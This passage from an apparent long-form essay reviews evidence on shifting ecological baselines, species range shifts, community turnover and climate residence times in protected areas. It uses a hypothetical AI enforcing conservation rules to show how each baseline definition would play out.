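Photographs cover much less time than pollen but can show a single hillside. One series, taken from Power House Cliff in Jasper National Park in the Canadian Rockies, belongs to the Mountain Legacy Project, a research group that retakes old survey photographs from the same spots. According to the University of Victoria's *Ecological novelty and climate change*, the earliest image, from 1915, shows open, savanna-like land that later became a dense forest of lodgepole pine. Mountain pine beetles heavily damaged the forest from the early 2000s, and an intense wildfire burned it in 2024. Repeated photographs from other points in the valley, and from the air, show that open forest and grassland shrank more generally as the tree canopy closed.

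*Power House Cliff* (Rhemtulla, 2026) attributes the beetle's rapid spread to a ban on burning as well as to warmer winters. Colonial administrations did not understand what fire did in the valley and outlawed deliberate burning, so the trees aged and became more alike. Cold winters had kept the beetle out, and once they warmed, the forest was no longer patchy enough to slow it. Park staff have recently tried to bring back low-intensity fire.

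A baseline definition would give an enforcing AI very different work in this valley depending on the year in the rule.

| Baseline year | State of the land | What the rule would require after the fire |
|---|---|---|
| 1915 | Open and savanna-like | Keep young trees sparse, by burning or felling |
| 1995 | Dense pine, before the beetle outbreak | Let the pines grow back, or plant them, and put out fires |
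| 2019 | Pine forest damaged by beetles | Unclear, since hardly anyone would want to recreate an outbreak |
| 2025 | Burnt ground | Stop the forest from returning |

The two years that *AI 2040* treats as interchangeable, 1995 and 2025, call for opposite actions in this valley.

The oldest photograph doesn't necessarily show the natural state, because its date depends only on when the surveyors came. People's fires had probably helped keep the valley open, so the 1915 view probably shows a managed landscape. If so, a process definition would forbid the burning needed to restore it. The Mountain Legacy Project's *New publication ecological novelty induced by climate change* (2026) announces a review that considers resisting new conditions, adapting to them and actively managing for them. A manager who resists has to choose an earlier state to maintain, and in Jasper the choice isn't obvious.

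### A baseline with no date

Drafters could also choose a reference condition that never existed. In *The Late‐Quaternary Extinctions Gave Rise to Functionally Novel Herbivore Assemblages*, Schowanek, Davis and colleagues (2025) asked which large plant-eating mammals would live in each part of the world today if people had not affected their ranges during the last 130,000 years. In that scenario, mammoths, ground sloths and many other large animals would not have gone extinct over roughly the last 50,000 years.

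The researchers sorted 502 species, 200 of them extinct, into 24 types by body weight, diet and way of life. They divided the land into squares about 96 kilometres across. For each square they worked out what share of the species belonged to each type, both today and in the imagined world. They then measured the gap with the squared chord distance, an index that pollen analysts often use:

*d* = the sum, over all types, of (√*p* − √*q*)²

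Here *p* is a type's share today and *q* is its share in the imagined world. The distance ranges from 0, for identical shares, to 2, for no types in common. Suppose a place would have had four species, each of a different type, and has lost the two largest. Each of the two survivors now makes up half of the species instead of a quarter, and the distance is about 0.59.

Schowanek and colleagues called a square functionally novel if the distance was at least 0.57, a figure they took from the gaps between the herbivore communities of Africa's rainforests, savannas and deserts today. The example place would just qualify, as did 47% of the squares in the study. A threshold of 0.4, which researchers have used for vegetation across whole continents, raised the share to 64%. A threshold of 0.81, the next smallest gap between the African communities, lowered it to 23% and would exclude the example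 place.

Nobody can survey the imagined world to check it. Most of the maps for extinct species are based on the current ranges of living species found at the same fossil sites, but a single deposit can mix animals that never lived alongside each other. The 47% figure also measures only missing kinds of animals, not how their absence affected the vegetation. The researchers still consider it conservative, partly because they ignored how many animals of each species there were. This seems right, since a square with fifty wild deer scored the same as one with fifty thousand.

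Such a baseline has an advantage for a long-lived rule because it describes where animals would live now, so an enforcing AI could recalculate it as the climate changes instead of being tied to one year. As with a process definition, the drafters would have to say whether human-caused warming counts as interference. If the invented mountain is in Europe, the rule might also require large grazing animals that no surveyor saw in 2030. Living species could fill many of the empty roles, because only two of the 24 types have died out worldwide. However, the researchers warn that such broad types make species look more interchangeable than they are.

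Schowanek and colleagues also cite evidence that communities of large mammals kept a stable set of roles for 700,000 years or more while the species in them changed. Like the evidence from the tropical forest sites, this suggests that a loose description of an ecosystem stays true for much longer than a list of its species. But a definition based on roles would permit a substitute for almost any species.

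### Forgetting between generations and within one life

Rhemtulla notes that in Jasper, people's image of the ideal national park became more uniform as the trees did. The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly had described this kind of change in a one-page 1995 essay, *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries*. He argued that each generation of fisheries scientists takes as its baseline the fish stocks that existed when its members began their careers. By the time the next generation starts, stocks have fallen further, and it accepts the lower level as normal. Pauly described a colleague's grandfather who, in the 1920s, was annoyed by bluefin tuna getting tangled in his mackerel nets in the Kattegat, between Denmark and Sweden. Scientists' data seldom included such accounts, so they measured losses from too late a date.

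In Pauly's account, knowledge of the past is lost as older people retire or die, even if nobody misremembers anything. Researchers call this generational amnesia. In personal amnesia, someone who lived through a decline forgets it and comes to think that the past was much like the present. Older people can also remember a richer past that never existed. If old people describe more fish than young people do, an interviewer therefore needs a record of actual fish numbers before drawing conclusions.

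Jones, Turvey and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation*, asked 330 people about long-term changes in ten British bird species and compared the answers with survey data. Older people's answers agreed significantly better with the data than younger people's, so nostalgia alone can't explain the difference. Older people were also more likely to think that three declining species needed more conservation action.

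Fishers show a similar pattern. *Fishers' knowledge detects ecological decay in the Mediterranean Sea* draws on 2019 interviews with 53 trawler fishers in three Italian ports. The youngest generation named over 80% fewer depleted species of seabed animals than the oldest. *Local Ecological Knowledge and Scientific Data Reveal Overexploitation by Multigear Artisanal Fisheries* reports that in Arraial do Cabo, Brazil, 73% of the older beach-seine fishermen recognised one shark species as overfished, while beginners believed it was naturally rare. That difference would matter a lot to someone drawing up a species list, because a depleted shark species needs to recover, while a naturally rare one might only need to be left alone.

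*Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome* (Soga and Gaston, 2024) covers 73 studies containing 77 measures of how people of different ages see environmental conditions. Older people had the higher baseline in 55 of the 64 measures with a clear direction, or 86%. The share drops to 71% if the 13 unclear or conflicting measures are included. The method counts only the direction of each difference, not its size or statistical significance, and 60 of the 77 measures came from farmers, fishers and others in similar work. Every study compared people of different ages at one time, and none followed the same people over the years, so the age gap may partly reflect other differences between the generations.

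Some studies have found little evidence of shifting baselines. In *Is there evidence of shifting baseline syndrome in environmental managers?*, Jones, Turvey and Papworth (2021) interviewed 44 professionals and volunteers who managed or monitored birds in England. Their length of experience had no significant effect on what they thought the present, maximum or target numbers of six species were. The researchers calculated that a larger sample might have revealed an effect, but one too small to matter much in practice. Experience may well have made little difference because people in these jobs can usually look up old counts.

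da Silva, Centeno-Alvarado and colleagues (2026), in *Forest Degradation as a Potential Driver of Shifting Baseline Syndrome*, also found fairly stable perceptions across age groups, in two Brazilian communities where 88 and 130 people took part. But they asked whether each of ten medicinal plants had increased, decreased or stayed the same since the person's childhood or first contact with it. Someone of eighty who had seen a tree almost vanish and someone of twenty who had seen a slight decline would both have answered "decreased", so the question could easily have missed the effect. Knowledge of the plants' uses did seem more secure beside the better-protected forest, where the network of people passing it on looked more resilient.

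The evidence as a whole makes generational amnesia likely where people rely on their own experience. The evidence is much weaker for people who work with long records, and an enforcing AI would presumably take over some of their work.

### Whether a perfect archive would solve the problem

If the AI on the mountain kept every survey, satellite image and sound recording from 2030 onwards, it would avoid both kinds of amnesia. Soga and Gaston note that giving people information about past conditions often has a limited and short-lived effect, but a machine can consult the same records before every decision. Imperial College London's *Village bird study highlights loss of wildlife knowledge* (2009) quotes a co-author of a study of people's memories of birds in an English village, who warned that time can warp memories and that "nothing can replace long-term independent monitoring".

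An archive begins at a particular date and holds only what people thought to measure. If a 2030 survey leaves out soil fungi, better storage later will not recover the missing data. For anything before the archive begins, the AI would depend on pollen, fossils and photographs, all of which have gaps.

Even a complete record doesn't determine which date to use as the baseline. *Addressing environmental misperceptions for nature recovery* analysed answers from 1,018 people in Qunli New Town, China, about changes in green space, water quality and the number of fish species. Whether an answer was correct depended on whether the person's own starting year came before or after the trend reversed, so two residents could give opposite answers about water quality and both be right.

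Meteorologists have excellent records and still use two baselines. Weather services compare current temperatures with a thirty-year average that they move forward every decade, most recently to 1991–2020. The World Meteorological Organization also keeps 1961–1990 as a fixed reference for tracking long-term climate change. The moving average helps a farmer judge whether this spring is unusually cold, but it hides much of the warming. A reference set of forests that moves forward in the same way also hides long-term change, however much older data the AI stores.

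If drafters accept any condition within the recorded range instead of choosing a year, the length of the record determines how strict the rule is. In Jasper, the range from 1915 to 2025 already includes open land, dense pine and burnt ground. A range that goes back to the ice age can include vegetation that no living person would recognise as belonging there. Adding past states can also lower a forest's novelty score, just as adding comparison sites can.

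Perfect memory can also make a rule too strict. By 2330, people near the mountain may have known the slope only as an oak wood, and many may love it. An AI that compared it with 2030 would still report three centuries of damage and call for the oaks to be removed. Forgetting would help there by letting people accept a change they couldn't undo. But it would do harm in Arraial do Cabo, where young fishermen who think a shark is naturally rare have little reason to let it recover. The archive would show that firs and sharks were both once common, but to decide whether to restore either, the AI would also need to know whether recovery was still possible and what the rule was for.

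## Field surveys: how far species and communities have already moved

Much of an enforcing AI's archive would come from field surveys, in which people record the species at a place and return years later to record them again. Surveys from the past few decades show much less orderly movement than the usual expectation, which is that plants and animals will follow the temperatures they are used to by moving towards the poles, up mountains or into deeper water. If they all did this at one speed, a rule could keep protecting a community by moving its boundary along with it.

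### How many species move as expected

*Climate change and the global redistribution of biodiversity* (Rubenstein, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2023), a systematic review of published range shifts, is the broadest check of this expectation. It excluded forecasts and included only studies that had recorded where a species lived on at least two occasions. The 315 articles it covered contained 32,632 estimates for 12,009 species. One species can supply several estimates because researchers measure the cold edge, warm edge and middle of its range separately.

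Only 46.6% of the shifts in latitude, elevation or depth went in the expected direction. The other 53.4% includes cases where a species stayed put as well as those where it moved the wrong way. The expected shift was most common for movement towards the poles (49.7%), less common for movement uphill (42.9%) and least common for movement into deeper water (36.3%).

Average speeds look closer to what ecologists expected. Ranges moved 11.8 km per decade towards the poles and 9 metres per decade uphill, with no significant change in depth. A minority of fast movers can produce such an average even if most species hardly move. A species climbing 9 metres per decade would take about 550 years to cross the invented reserve's 500 metres of mountainside. The reserve's firs have almost gone after a century, so they moved much faster than the average species has so far, though future warming may well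 be faster too.

The cold edges of species' ranges advanced towards the poles by 19.7 km per decade, while the warm edges retreated by only 0.5 km. At those rates, a range would expand more than it shifted. Part of the gap may be real, because populations can persist for a long time in a climate that no longer suits them. Another part probably comes from survey methods, since arrivals are easier to detect than disappearances. On mountains, the difference between upper and lower edges was not significant.

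On average, insects moved significantly uphill and fish significantly downhill, while plants showed no significant movement in latitude or elevation. A statistical model that included the type of organism, the range edge, the ecosystem and the survey method explained only about 14% of the variation in how fast species moved. Rainfall, farming, competitors and terrain may account for some of the rest, but most studies did not test whether species were following rainfall.

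Rubenstein and colleagues also found that studies of a single species reported larger shifts than studies of many species, perhaps because researchers tend to publish striking cases. About 90% of the estimates came from the Northern Hemisphere and a similar share came from land, so an enforcer in a tropical sea would have little evidence to work from.

Genetic differences may partly explain why neighbouring species respond differently to the same warming. Oliveira, Bertrand and colleagues (2026), in *Genetic Diversity Impacts Climate‐Induced Species Range Shifts*, matched 4,673 shifts in latitude with genetic data for 1,888 species. Genetically diverse species advanced faster at the cold edges of their ranges under moderate warming, and lost less ground at the warm edges under rapid warming. The analysis included only 295 estimates for warm edges. It also left out every species that moved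 against the local temperature trend, so it can't explain those shifts. Surveys that record only where species live can't detect these genetic differences.

### Birds in Europe and Wisconsin

European birds are an unusually good test of whether climate alone can predict where a species will move. Ornithologists mapped the continent's breeding birds in 1985–1988 and again in 2013–2017, using squares 50 km across. Howard, Marjakangas and colleagues (2023), in *Local colonisations and extinctions of European birds are poorly explained by changes*, compared the two maps for 378 species. The centre of a species' range moved by a median of 71 km, with a 95% interval of 6 to 638 km. The median direction was almost due north, but individual species moved in nearly every direction. The number of occupied squares grew by more than 5% for 140 species and fell by more than 5% for 110.

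The researchers then fitted models to each bird's range and climate in the first period, and used the observed climate of the second period to predict its new range. Errors in forecasting the climate therefore can't explain the differences between the predicted and actual shifts. The climate-only models predicted a median speed of 3.4 km a year, while the observed median was 2.4. They also predicted much more uniform directions than the birds actually took. Adding changes in land cover lowered the predicted median to 2.2 km a year, but the predicted distances and directions still differed significantly from the real ones.

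Birds tended to colonise squares close to existing populations, in places where the climate had already suited them in the 1980s. They tended to disappear from places where it had suited them poorly. Changes in the climate's suitability had a smaller effect. Some species, such as the brambling, a northern finch, did follow the predictions closely.

Thirty years may be too short for many birds to catch up with the changing climate, so these findings don't show that birds are unaffected by it. But an AI that moved a reserve's boundary every decade to match where a climate model predicted the birds would often have protected the wrong squares.

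A smaller comparison shows how much the answer depends on the species. Stallworth, Anich and Zuckerberg (2025), in *Poleward Range Shifts of Breeding Birds in Wisconsin*, used atlases from 1995–2000 and 2015–2019. They chose 84 birds whose ranges end inside the state, 31 of them southern species and 53 northern ones, and located each edge by averaging the latitude of the ten outermost survey blocks. The southern species as a group pushed their northern edges further north. The southern edges of the northern species did not move as a group, although the average latitude of those birds did shift north. Single species did almost anything:

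| Bird | Change in occupied blocks | Movement of its range edge in Wisconsin |
|---|---|---|
| Wild Turkey | +98% | Northern edge 111 km north |
| Red-bellied Woodpecker | +43% | Northern edge 88 km north |
| Canada Jay | −80% | Southern edge 31 km north |
| Connecticut Warbler | −82% | Southern edge 71 km north |
| Merlin | +339% | Southern edge 235 km south |
| Northern Parula | +3%, not significant | Southern edge 153 km south |

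A single boundary could not follow all of Wisconsin's northern birds, because the jay's range edge moved north and the merlin's moved south. Some measured shifts may also be unreliable. The parula's edge moved 153 km while the number of blocks it occupied hardly changed, so a few outlying records may have been enough to produce that shift.

### What a species-list rule would have to follow

An enforcing AI could cope with much of this if its rule named separate species. It could redraw each species' boundary after every survey, in more detail than any human agency would attempt. A rule that named a community would be harder to apply, because the community's species would have to stay together.

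Suppose that fir and beech start out between 1,200 and 1,700 metres on the invented mountain. By the next survey, the fir belt runs from 1,400 to 1,900 metres and the beech belt from 1,250 to 1,750. A rule that protects each species wherever it grows now covers 650 metres of elevation instead of 500, while a rule that protects "fir and beech forest" covers only the 350 metres where the two overlap. That overlap will disappear if the belts keep moving apart.

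*Climate change creates rapid species turnover in montane communities* combined old and recent surveys of the upper and lower elevation limits of plants, insects, birds and other animals, covering 719 cases. On average, 36% of the pairings between species that lived at the same elevation disappeared during a study, and newly formed pairings made up 34%. About 12% of species changed per decade. The highest rate, almost 64%, came from 30 reptiles and amphibians in Madagascar, but that study lasted only ten years, so a few good or bad seasons could have had a large effect.

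The word "occupy" needs a definition too. Stallworth and colleagues point out that one new record is enough to show that a bird has colonised a block, while showing its loss takes a whole multi-year atlas without a detection. If a rule adopted the same standard, protection would spread quickly to new ground and end slowly on old ground. That seems sensible where a population lingers and might recover, but it would keep protecting land that a species had already abandoned. The drafters would have to state how many years of failed searches end protection and how thorough each search must be.

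### The same number of species, but different ones

A reserve can change a great deal without a net loss of species. In *Assemblage time series reveal biodiversity change but not systematic loss*, Dornelas, Gotelli and colleagues (2014) gathered 100 long-running surveys from land, fresh water and sea, with more than 6.1 million records. The number of species rose in 59 of the surveys and fell in 41, and the average trend was indistinguishable from zero, although the researchers had expected most places to have lost species.

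They also compared each later survey with the first one in its series, using the Jaccard index:

*J* = species found in both surveys / species found in either survey

Similarity to the first survey fell in 79 of the 100 series, by an average of 0.01 a year. Dornelas and colleagues describe this as a change in 10% of the species per decade, but replacing one species in twenty is enough to lower *J* by about 0.10, because the index counts both departures and arrivals. If a site has 20 species and one gives way to a newcomer, the two surveys share 19 species out of 21, and *J* falls from 1 to about 0.90. Simulations in which species came and went by chance produced almost no average decline. Later work, summarised in *No pervasive relationship between species size and local abundance trends*, has also found high turnover with no clear trend in local species numbers.

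An AI told to keep 20 species in a reserve could therefore report success even after other species had replaced all of the original 20, while one told to keep the original list would report violations almost everywhere. Neither report would show whether anyone had done damage.

Ecologists disagree about how much of the turnover comes from climate. Pinsky, Hillebrand and colleagues analysed 42,255 time series in *Warming and cooling catalyse widespread temporal turnover in biodiversity* and found faster turnover where temperatures had changed faster, whether up or down. Communities with few cooler or warmer spots nearby, and those on land under heavy human pressure, responded most strongly, with up to 48% of species replaced per decade.

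*Widespread slowdown in short-term species turnover despite accelerating climate change* (Nwankwo and Rossberg, 2026) looked instead at surveys one to five years apart. If warming were the main cause of short-term turnover, turnover should have sped up after about 1975, when global warming accelerated. Across 809 communities, the median turnover rate fell by a third. Nwankwo and Rossberg argue that much short-term turnover comes from the communities themselves, as new species arrive from the surrounding region and displace residents, and others later displace them. They compare this to a giant game of rock-paper-scissors. Turnover would then slow if pollution or habitat loss left fewer species able to arrive.

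They built a computer model in which this happens, so the explanation could work, but they allow that changes in survey methods or better management may also have played a part. Their result doesn't contradict the link with temperature, because they accept that climate has a stronger effect over longer intervals. But it makes low turnover a poor measure of success, since an AI that rewarded stability could give its highest score to an isolated reserve that no new species could reach. *Cross-continental analysis of coastal biodiversity change* also rejects zero turnover as a management goal, because natural disturbance and regrowth change communities anyway.

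### Stretching a few decades into centuries

The surveys that Nwankwo and Rossberg used had a median length of seven years, and the longest ran for 44. Anyone writing a rule meant to last three centuries needs some estimate of change beyond that period, and the estimate depends heavily on how they extend the trend.

If similarity to the first survey keeps falling by 0.01 a year, nothing of the original list remains after a century. If it instead falls by a tenth of its current value each decade, about 35% remains after a century and 4% after three. If the same species keep leaving and returning, similarity may level off well above 35%. A few decades of noisy data aren't enough to distinguish these patterns reliably. Nwankwo and Rossberg cite a study of island birds in which species came and went with no overall direction between decades. A lasting trend appeared only over about a century,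 so a 40-year survey could have missed it.

The surveys also started late. Most of the series that Dornelas and colleagues used date from the last forty years, and they warn that their flat trend may therefore start from a baseline that had already shifted.

### New conditions inside protected areas

Kerr, Ordonez and colleagues (2025) found that high exposure to new ecological conditions is as common inside protected areas as across land as a whole. *Widespread ecological novelty across the terrestrial biosphere* maps three causes of these conditions worldwide (climate change, the loss of animals and disruption of the flora) and combines them into one measure. Exposure was high across 58% of all land, 58% of protected areas and 56% of key biodiversity areas, which are sites of particular importance for nature, whether or not they are legally protected. Climate change and the loss of animals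 contributed most.

A highly exposed ecosystem may not have transformed yet, because plants can lag well behind the climate. The title of Walentowitz's (2025) commentary on the map, *Ecological novelty is the new norm on our planet*, is therefore a little stronger than the evidence, unless "novelty" includes pressures whose effects have yet to appear. The matching figures do not prove that protection is useless, because the reserves might have been worse off without it. But they do show the limits of defining a protected ecosystem by its boundary, since the climate inside a reserve would still change even if an AI kept out every logger and hunter.

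A 2026 review led by Claire Wright of the University of Victoria collects cases in which climate change has already created unprecedented conditions. According to the university's *New review examines ecological novelty in a changing climate* (2026), it draws on more than 200 examples from land and sea, ranging from microorganisms to the workings of whole ecosystems. The examples show how varied the changes are but not how common, because they are not a random sample of the world's ecosystems.

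Some of the new conditions come from efforts to deal with climate change. The University of Victoria gives the example of large solar projects, which can alter a site's plants and runoff. Under a process definition, an enforcing AI would have to treat solar panels as human interference and keep them out of a reserve.

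## Models: how long a fixed boundary keeps its climate

A boundary definition is the easiest of the seven for a machine to apply, because coordinates never change. The climate inside the boundary still shifts, and researchers can estimate how long a reserve will keep its current climate using only the reserve's width and the speed at which the local climate is moving. They don't need to know anything about the species that live there.

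### Climate velocity and residence time

Scott Loarie and colleagues introduced the method in the journal *Nature* in 2009. Loarie explained the question behind it in Scientific American's *Velocity of Climate Change Varies from Mountain to Marsh*: "how far do you have to go to reach a new climate?" Climate velocity is the speed at which a given climate moves across the land:

Climate velocity (km per year) = change over time (°C per year) / change over distance (°C per km)

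Suppose a region warms by 0.03°C a year. On a plain where the temperature falls by 0.01°C per kilometre towards the pole, an animal would have to move 3 km a year to stay at the same temperature. Mountain air cools by roughly 6°C per 1,000 metres of height, so on a slope that rises 200 metres per kilometre, the temperature falls by about 1.2°C per kilometre. At the same rate of warming, the velocity there is only 25 metres a year because cooler air is much nearer.

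Loarie and colleagues estimated that climates will shift by an average of 0.42 km a year worldwide, and by more than 1 km a year in over a quarter of the world's biomes.

Residence time is the number of years before a reserve's present climate has left its boundaries. It equals the reserve's diameter divided by the climate velocity. Few reserves are circles, so researchers use the diameter of a circle with the same area *A*:

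Residence time (years) = 2√(*A*/π) / climate velocity

If the climate moves 0.5 km a year, a reserve of 100 square kilometres, about 11.3 km across, keeps its climate for about 23 years. A reserve of 10,000 square kilometres has a hundred times the area but is only ten times as wide, about 113 km, so it keeps its climate for about 226 years. A long, narrow reserve will keep its climate longer than the formula predicts if it runs in the direction the climate is moving, and for less time if it lies across that direction.

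Loarie and colleagues calculated that only 8% of the world's protected areas had residence times of more than a century.

### What the projections show for existing reserves

Cimatti, Mezzanotte and colleagues (2025), in *The Accelerating Exposure of European Protected Areas to Climate Change*, applied the method to Europe at 1 km resolution. They used average temperature and yearly precipitation from three climate models, and compared 1981–2010 with 2041–2070. On average, Europe's protected areas would keep their climate for 25.5 years with low emissions, 12.2 with high emissions and 8.0 with very high emissions. Across Europe as a whole, the median velocity was 1.77 km a year in the earlier period. By mid-century it would fall to 0.73 with low emissions and rise to 3.22 with very high emissions.

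The table applies these speeds to the two example reserves. The last column shows how large a round reserve would have to be to keep its climate for 300 years if the speed stayed constant.

| Climate velocity | Residence time, 100 km² | Residence time, 10,000 km² | Area needed for 300 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 km a year | 23 years | 226 years | 17,700 km² |
| 0.73 km a year | 15 years | 155 years | 37,700 km² |
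| 3.22 km a year | 3.5 years | 35 years | 733,000 km² |

The area in the middle row is a little smaller than Switzerland, while the one in the bottom row is larger than France.

Climate residence times are shortest in flat country. Cimatti and colleagues found medians of less than five years in the northern forests, the Hungarian plain and the steppes, even with low emissions. Hortobágy, a protected area in Hungary, had a climate velocity of 17.14 km a year. At that speed, even the reserve of 10,000 square kilometres would lose its climate in under seven years.

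These figures are less alarming than they sound. On the plain described above, a reserve 11.3 km wide is only about 0.11°C warmer at one edge than at the other. Warming of 0.03°C a year matches that difference in less than four years, and by the formula, the reserve's climate is then gone. But a tenth of a degree does not destroy a forest, and the weather varies by much more than that from one year to the next. A short residence time on flat land mostly means that the reserve has no cooler ground for its species to move to. An enforcing AI should not treat it as a forecast of when they will die out.

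Cimatti and colleagues also used a measure that doesn't require an exact climate match. For each place, they looked for the nearest spot whose future climate would be close enough to the place's present one, given how much the climate there had varied in the past. They then divided the distance to that spot by the years between the present and future periods. The median was 1.38 km a year with low emissions and 3.25 km a year with very high emissions. In the most extreme combination of model and emissions, 12.6% of the study area had no match within 1,500 km.

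They report that 67% of Europe's protected areas lie in hotspots of exposure. A hotspot is any place in the top quarter of values on at least one of three measures. If the three were unrelated, about 58% of randomly placed reserves would qualify, so the 67% figure is weaker evidence of unusual exposure than it seems. Protected areas had only slightly higher velocities than similar unprotected land.

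Mountains have low climate velocities but some of the largest changes in climate at any one spot. A plant that can't move faces at least as much change on a mountain as on a plain, but its seeds are much more likely to land somewhere suitable.

Results look less drastic when researchers sort climates into broad zones. In *Projected climate zone shifts could undermine the effectiveness of global protected areas*, Cui, Frazier and colleagues (2025) found that about 20% of the world's protected land would change zone by mid-century, whatever happens to emissions. By 2100 the share could reach 40% under RCP8.5, a standard scenario with very high emissions. On a similar path, Cimatti and colleagues' average European reserve loses its climate within eight years. Much of the contrast comes from how the studies define "climate". A reserve in the middle of a zone can warm by two degrees without leaving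 it, while one near the edge can change zone after slight warming. If a rule required an enforcing AI to act when a reserve's climate had changed, the width of the drafters' climate classes could affect when it acted more than the weather records did.

A change of zone can have quite different consequences. In an earlier version of this work, Cui, in *Changes of Climate Zones and Their Implications for Biodiversity*, a doctoral dissertation, put the affected share under RCP8.5 at 38% of protected land and divided much of it into four groups:

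- 8% of protected land would have a new kind of climate.
- 7% would lose a climate that was disappearing.
- 8% had a climate that would move outside the protected network.
- 6% had a climate that would move onto land dominated by people.

In the last two groups, a suitable climate still exists, but on land that an enforcer has no power to protect under a boundary definition.

Hoffmann, Irl and Beierkuhnlein (2019), in *Predicted climate shifts within terrestrial protected areas worldwide*, examined 137,432 protected areas and found that the most affected tend to be small, low-lying and uniform. The residence-time formula would predict this, since a shifting climate crosses a small reserve quickly and a uniform reserve has little variety of climate.

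When one reserve loses a climate, the network can still protect it if another reserve gains it. Elsen, Monahan and colleagues (2020), in *Keeping pace with climate change in global terrestrial protected areas*, therefore looked at the whole range of climates under protection. By 2070, they expect protection to decline in cold and warm climates and increase in cool and hot ones. They expect most countries to fail to protect more than 90% of their available climate at current levels. A country's result depended on how evenly its reserves covered its different climates, not on how much land they covered. A government could therefore meet the goal of protecting 30% of its land mainly with high, cold ground and still protect its range of climates poorly.

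### When the matching climate lies abroad

When most protected areas were set up, "it was assumed the climate was not changing", Sean Parks told The Wildlife Society. *Efficacy of the global protected area network is threatened by disappearing climates* (2022), a study he led, models a world 2°C warmer than before industrialisation. For 24% of protected land, no protected area within 500 km would still have that land's present climate. Climates that no reserve in the network has had before would appear on 36% of protected land.

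Many of the matches that do exist lie across a border. This was true of 23% of protected climates in Europe and more than half of those in Africa. A fence may stop animals from reaching them, and the neighbouring country may have different conservation laws.

*Global inequities and political borders challenge nature conservation under climate change* maps where this is likely to affect the most species. For mammals, the main areas include the US–Mexico border, the Andes, central and eastern Africa, the Himalayas, and the China–Russia border. For birds, western Amazonia stands out. In some of these places, governments already struggle to work together.

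An enforcing AI working for one government could identify the right valley in the next country but would have no authority to protect it. A treaty like the one in *AI 2040* could in principle give an enforcer authority on both sides of the border. The parties would have to agree to this in advance, because the country that the species move into would also have to accept restrictions on its land.

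### Projections to 2300 and 2500

Most projections stop in 2100, which is too early to judge a rule meant to last several centuries. In *Projected future climatic forcing on the global distribution of vegetation types* (2024), Allen, Hill and colleagues ran a climate model to the year 2500 for three standard emissions paths, RCP2.6 (deep cuts), RCP4.5 (moderate cuts) and RCP6 (limited cuts). They held greenhouse gas concentrations fixed after 2300. The average climate for each 20-year period went into a second model, which calculates what kinds of plants would grow best in each grid square and assigns the square to one of 26 biomes. The researchers also grouped the biomes into nine broader classes, such as temperate forest and tundra.

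| Emissions path | Land suited to a different biome than today | Land suited to a different broad class |
|---|---|---|
| RCP2.6 | Nearly 20% by 2080, falling to about 12% after 2250 | 13% by 2080, falling to about 9% after 2250 |
| RCP4.5 | About 35% by 2150, up to 40% by 2500 | 25% by 2150 |
| RCP6 | Up to 50% by 2500 | Up to 40% by 2500 |

Most of the change on the middle path comes before 2150, so if a boundary were drawn in 2030, the climate inside it would change most in the boundary's first 120 years.

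Biomes differ widely from these averages. Deserts mostly stay where they are. With deep cuts in emissions, one kind of cool conifer forest keeps about half of its present area after 500 years. On higher-emissions paths, its suitable climate could move entirely outside that area in as little as a century. Under RCP6, one type of tundra has no suitable land left by 2160 and another has none by 2300, so no boundary anywhere could then preserve them without artificial cooling.

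Even on the lowest path, 6–7% of the land becomes suited to a different biome in each 20-year period after 2100, although the share that differs from today stays at about 12%. Much of this land switches back and forth. An AI that checked each reserve every 20 years and treated any change of biome as a breach would keep raising alarms about changes that later reversed.

Also in 2024, Ordóñez and colleagues asked where climate change could produce novel ecosystems by 2100, 2200 and 2300. They looked for new combinations of climate conditions, climates that move faster than species can migrate, and the break-up of environmental patterns that now occur together. They found that novel ecosystems could cover more than 50% of the land by 2100 and more than 80% by 2300 without rapid cuts in emissions.

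Conradi, Eggli and colleagues (2024), in *Reassessment of the risks of climate change for terrestrial ecosystems*, reached a very different figure for novelty. They modelled the growth of 135,153 plant species and described each place by the share of species in each of 14 groups, such as evergreen trees or climbers, that its climate could support. By 2070, only 0.3–2.2% of land would have a combination of these shares found nowhere today. Parts of the Sahara will have unprecedented temperatures, for example, but hardly any plants can grow there now or will be able to later. Parts of the Amazon would come to suit the plants of the Cerrado, Brazil's savanna, which is a drastic change for the Amazon but to conditions that already exist elsewhere.

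The gap between 2% and 50% seems to come mostly from how the two studies define novelty, since the thirty years between 2070 and 2100 can hardly explain it. Conradi and colleagues' definition seems the better guide to what will grow, because plants don't respond to each extra degree in the same way everywhere. They still expect what the climate can support to change significantly on 33% of land with low emissions and 68% with very high emissions, so relying on a fixed boundary remains risky.

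### A suitable climate is not the same as a forest

Allen and colleagues' model assumes that vegetation is in equilibrium with the climate, meaning that every plant that can grow in a place has already arrived and every plant that can't has died. Twenty years is probably much too short for vegetation to reach that state. Estimates of tree migration range from 100 metres to 10 km a year, and many northern and temperate species may reach only a quarter to a half of their newly suitable land within a century. On a mountain that warms by 0.03°C a year, a given temperature moves about 50 metres uphill per decade, more than five times the average speed Rubenstein and colleagues found for species.

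The projected percentages are therefore best read as the share of land where the climate will favour a different biome. The vegetation itself may change much later. Fire or grazing can speed up the change by clearing the old plants, and people can prevent it by farming the land that a forest would need to cross. Allen and colleagues ignored farms and towns in their main results. The percentages changed little when they excluded land that people use, but they assumed that land use would stay as it was in 2017 until 2500.

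Their results also rest on a single climate model. Another group, using different models, estimated that 52% of land would change biome by 2100 under RCP4.5, compared with Allen and colleagues' 35%. The climate model kept ice sheets and sea level fixed, so it could not show plants spreading onto newly ice-free land or the sea flooding coastal reserves. Soils also stayed the same. Some of these simplifications make the future look too stable and others make it look too changeable. The ranking of the three emissions paths is more reliable than any one percentage, because the same simplifications apply to all three.

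Lyon, Gordon and colleagues (2026) argue in *Life on New Earth* that losing a biome is not the same as losing nature. Even if some biomes almost disappear, a different mix of species could replace them, rather than barren land. This is a fair point in favour of boundary definitions, which still keep bulldozers out of whatever grows there next, but it doesn't help a drafter who chose the boundary to save the fir forest.

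### Why emissions decide whether a boundary can work

Residence time is accurate only if the climate keeps moving at the same speed. If warming stops, the velocity from warming falls to zero, and any part of the old climate still inside the reserve can stay there. Over centuries, whether the reserve keeps any of its old climate depends on the total warming compared with the range of temperatures inside the boundary.

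The invented reserve extends from 1,200 to 1,700 metres, so its top is about 3°C cooler than its bottom. If the mountain warms by 1°C after 2030 and then stops, each temperature shifts about 170 metres uphill, and the reserve keeps two thirds of its original temperature range. If the mountain warms by 3°C, the reserve keeps essentially none of it. Warming by 3°C would take a century at 0.03°C a year, which fits the state of the firs in 2130.

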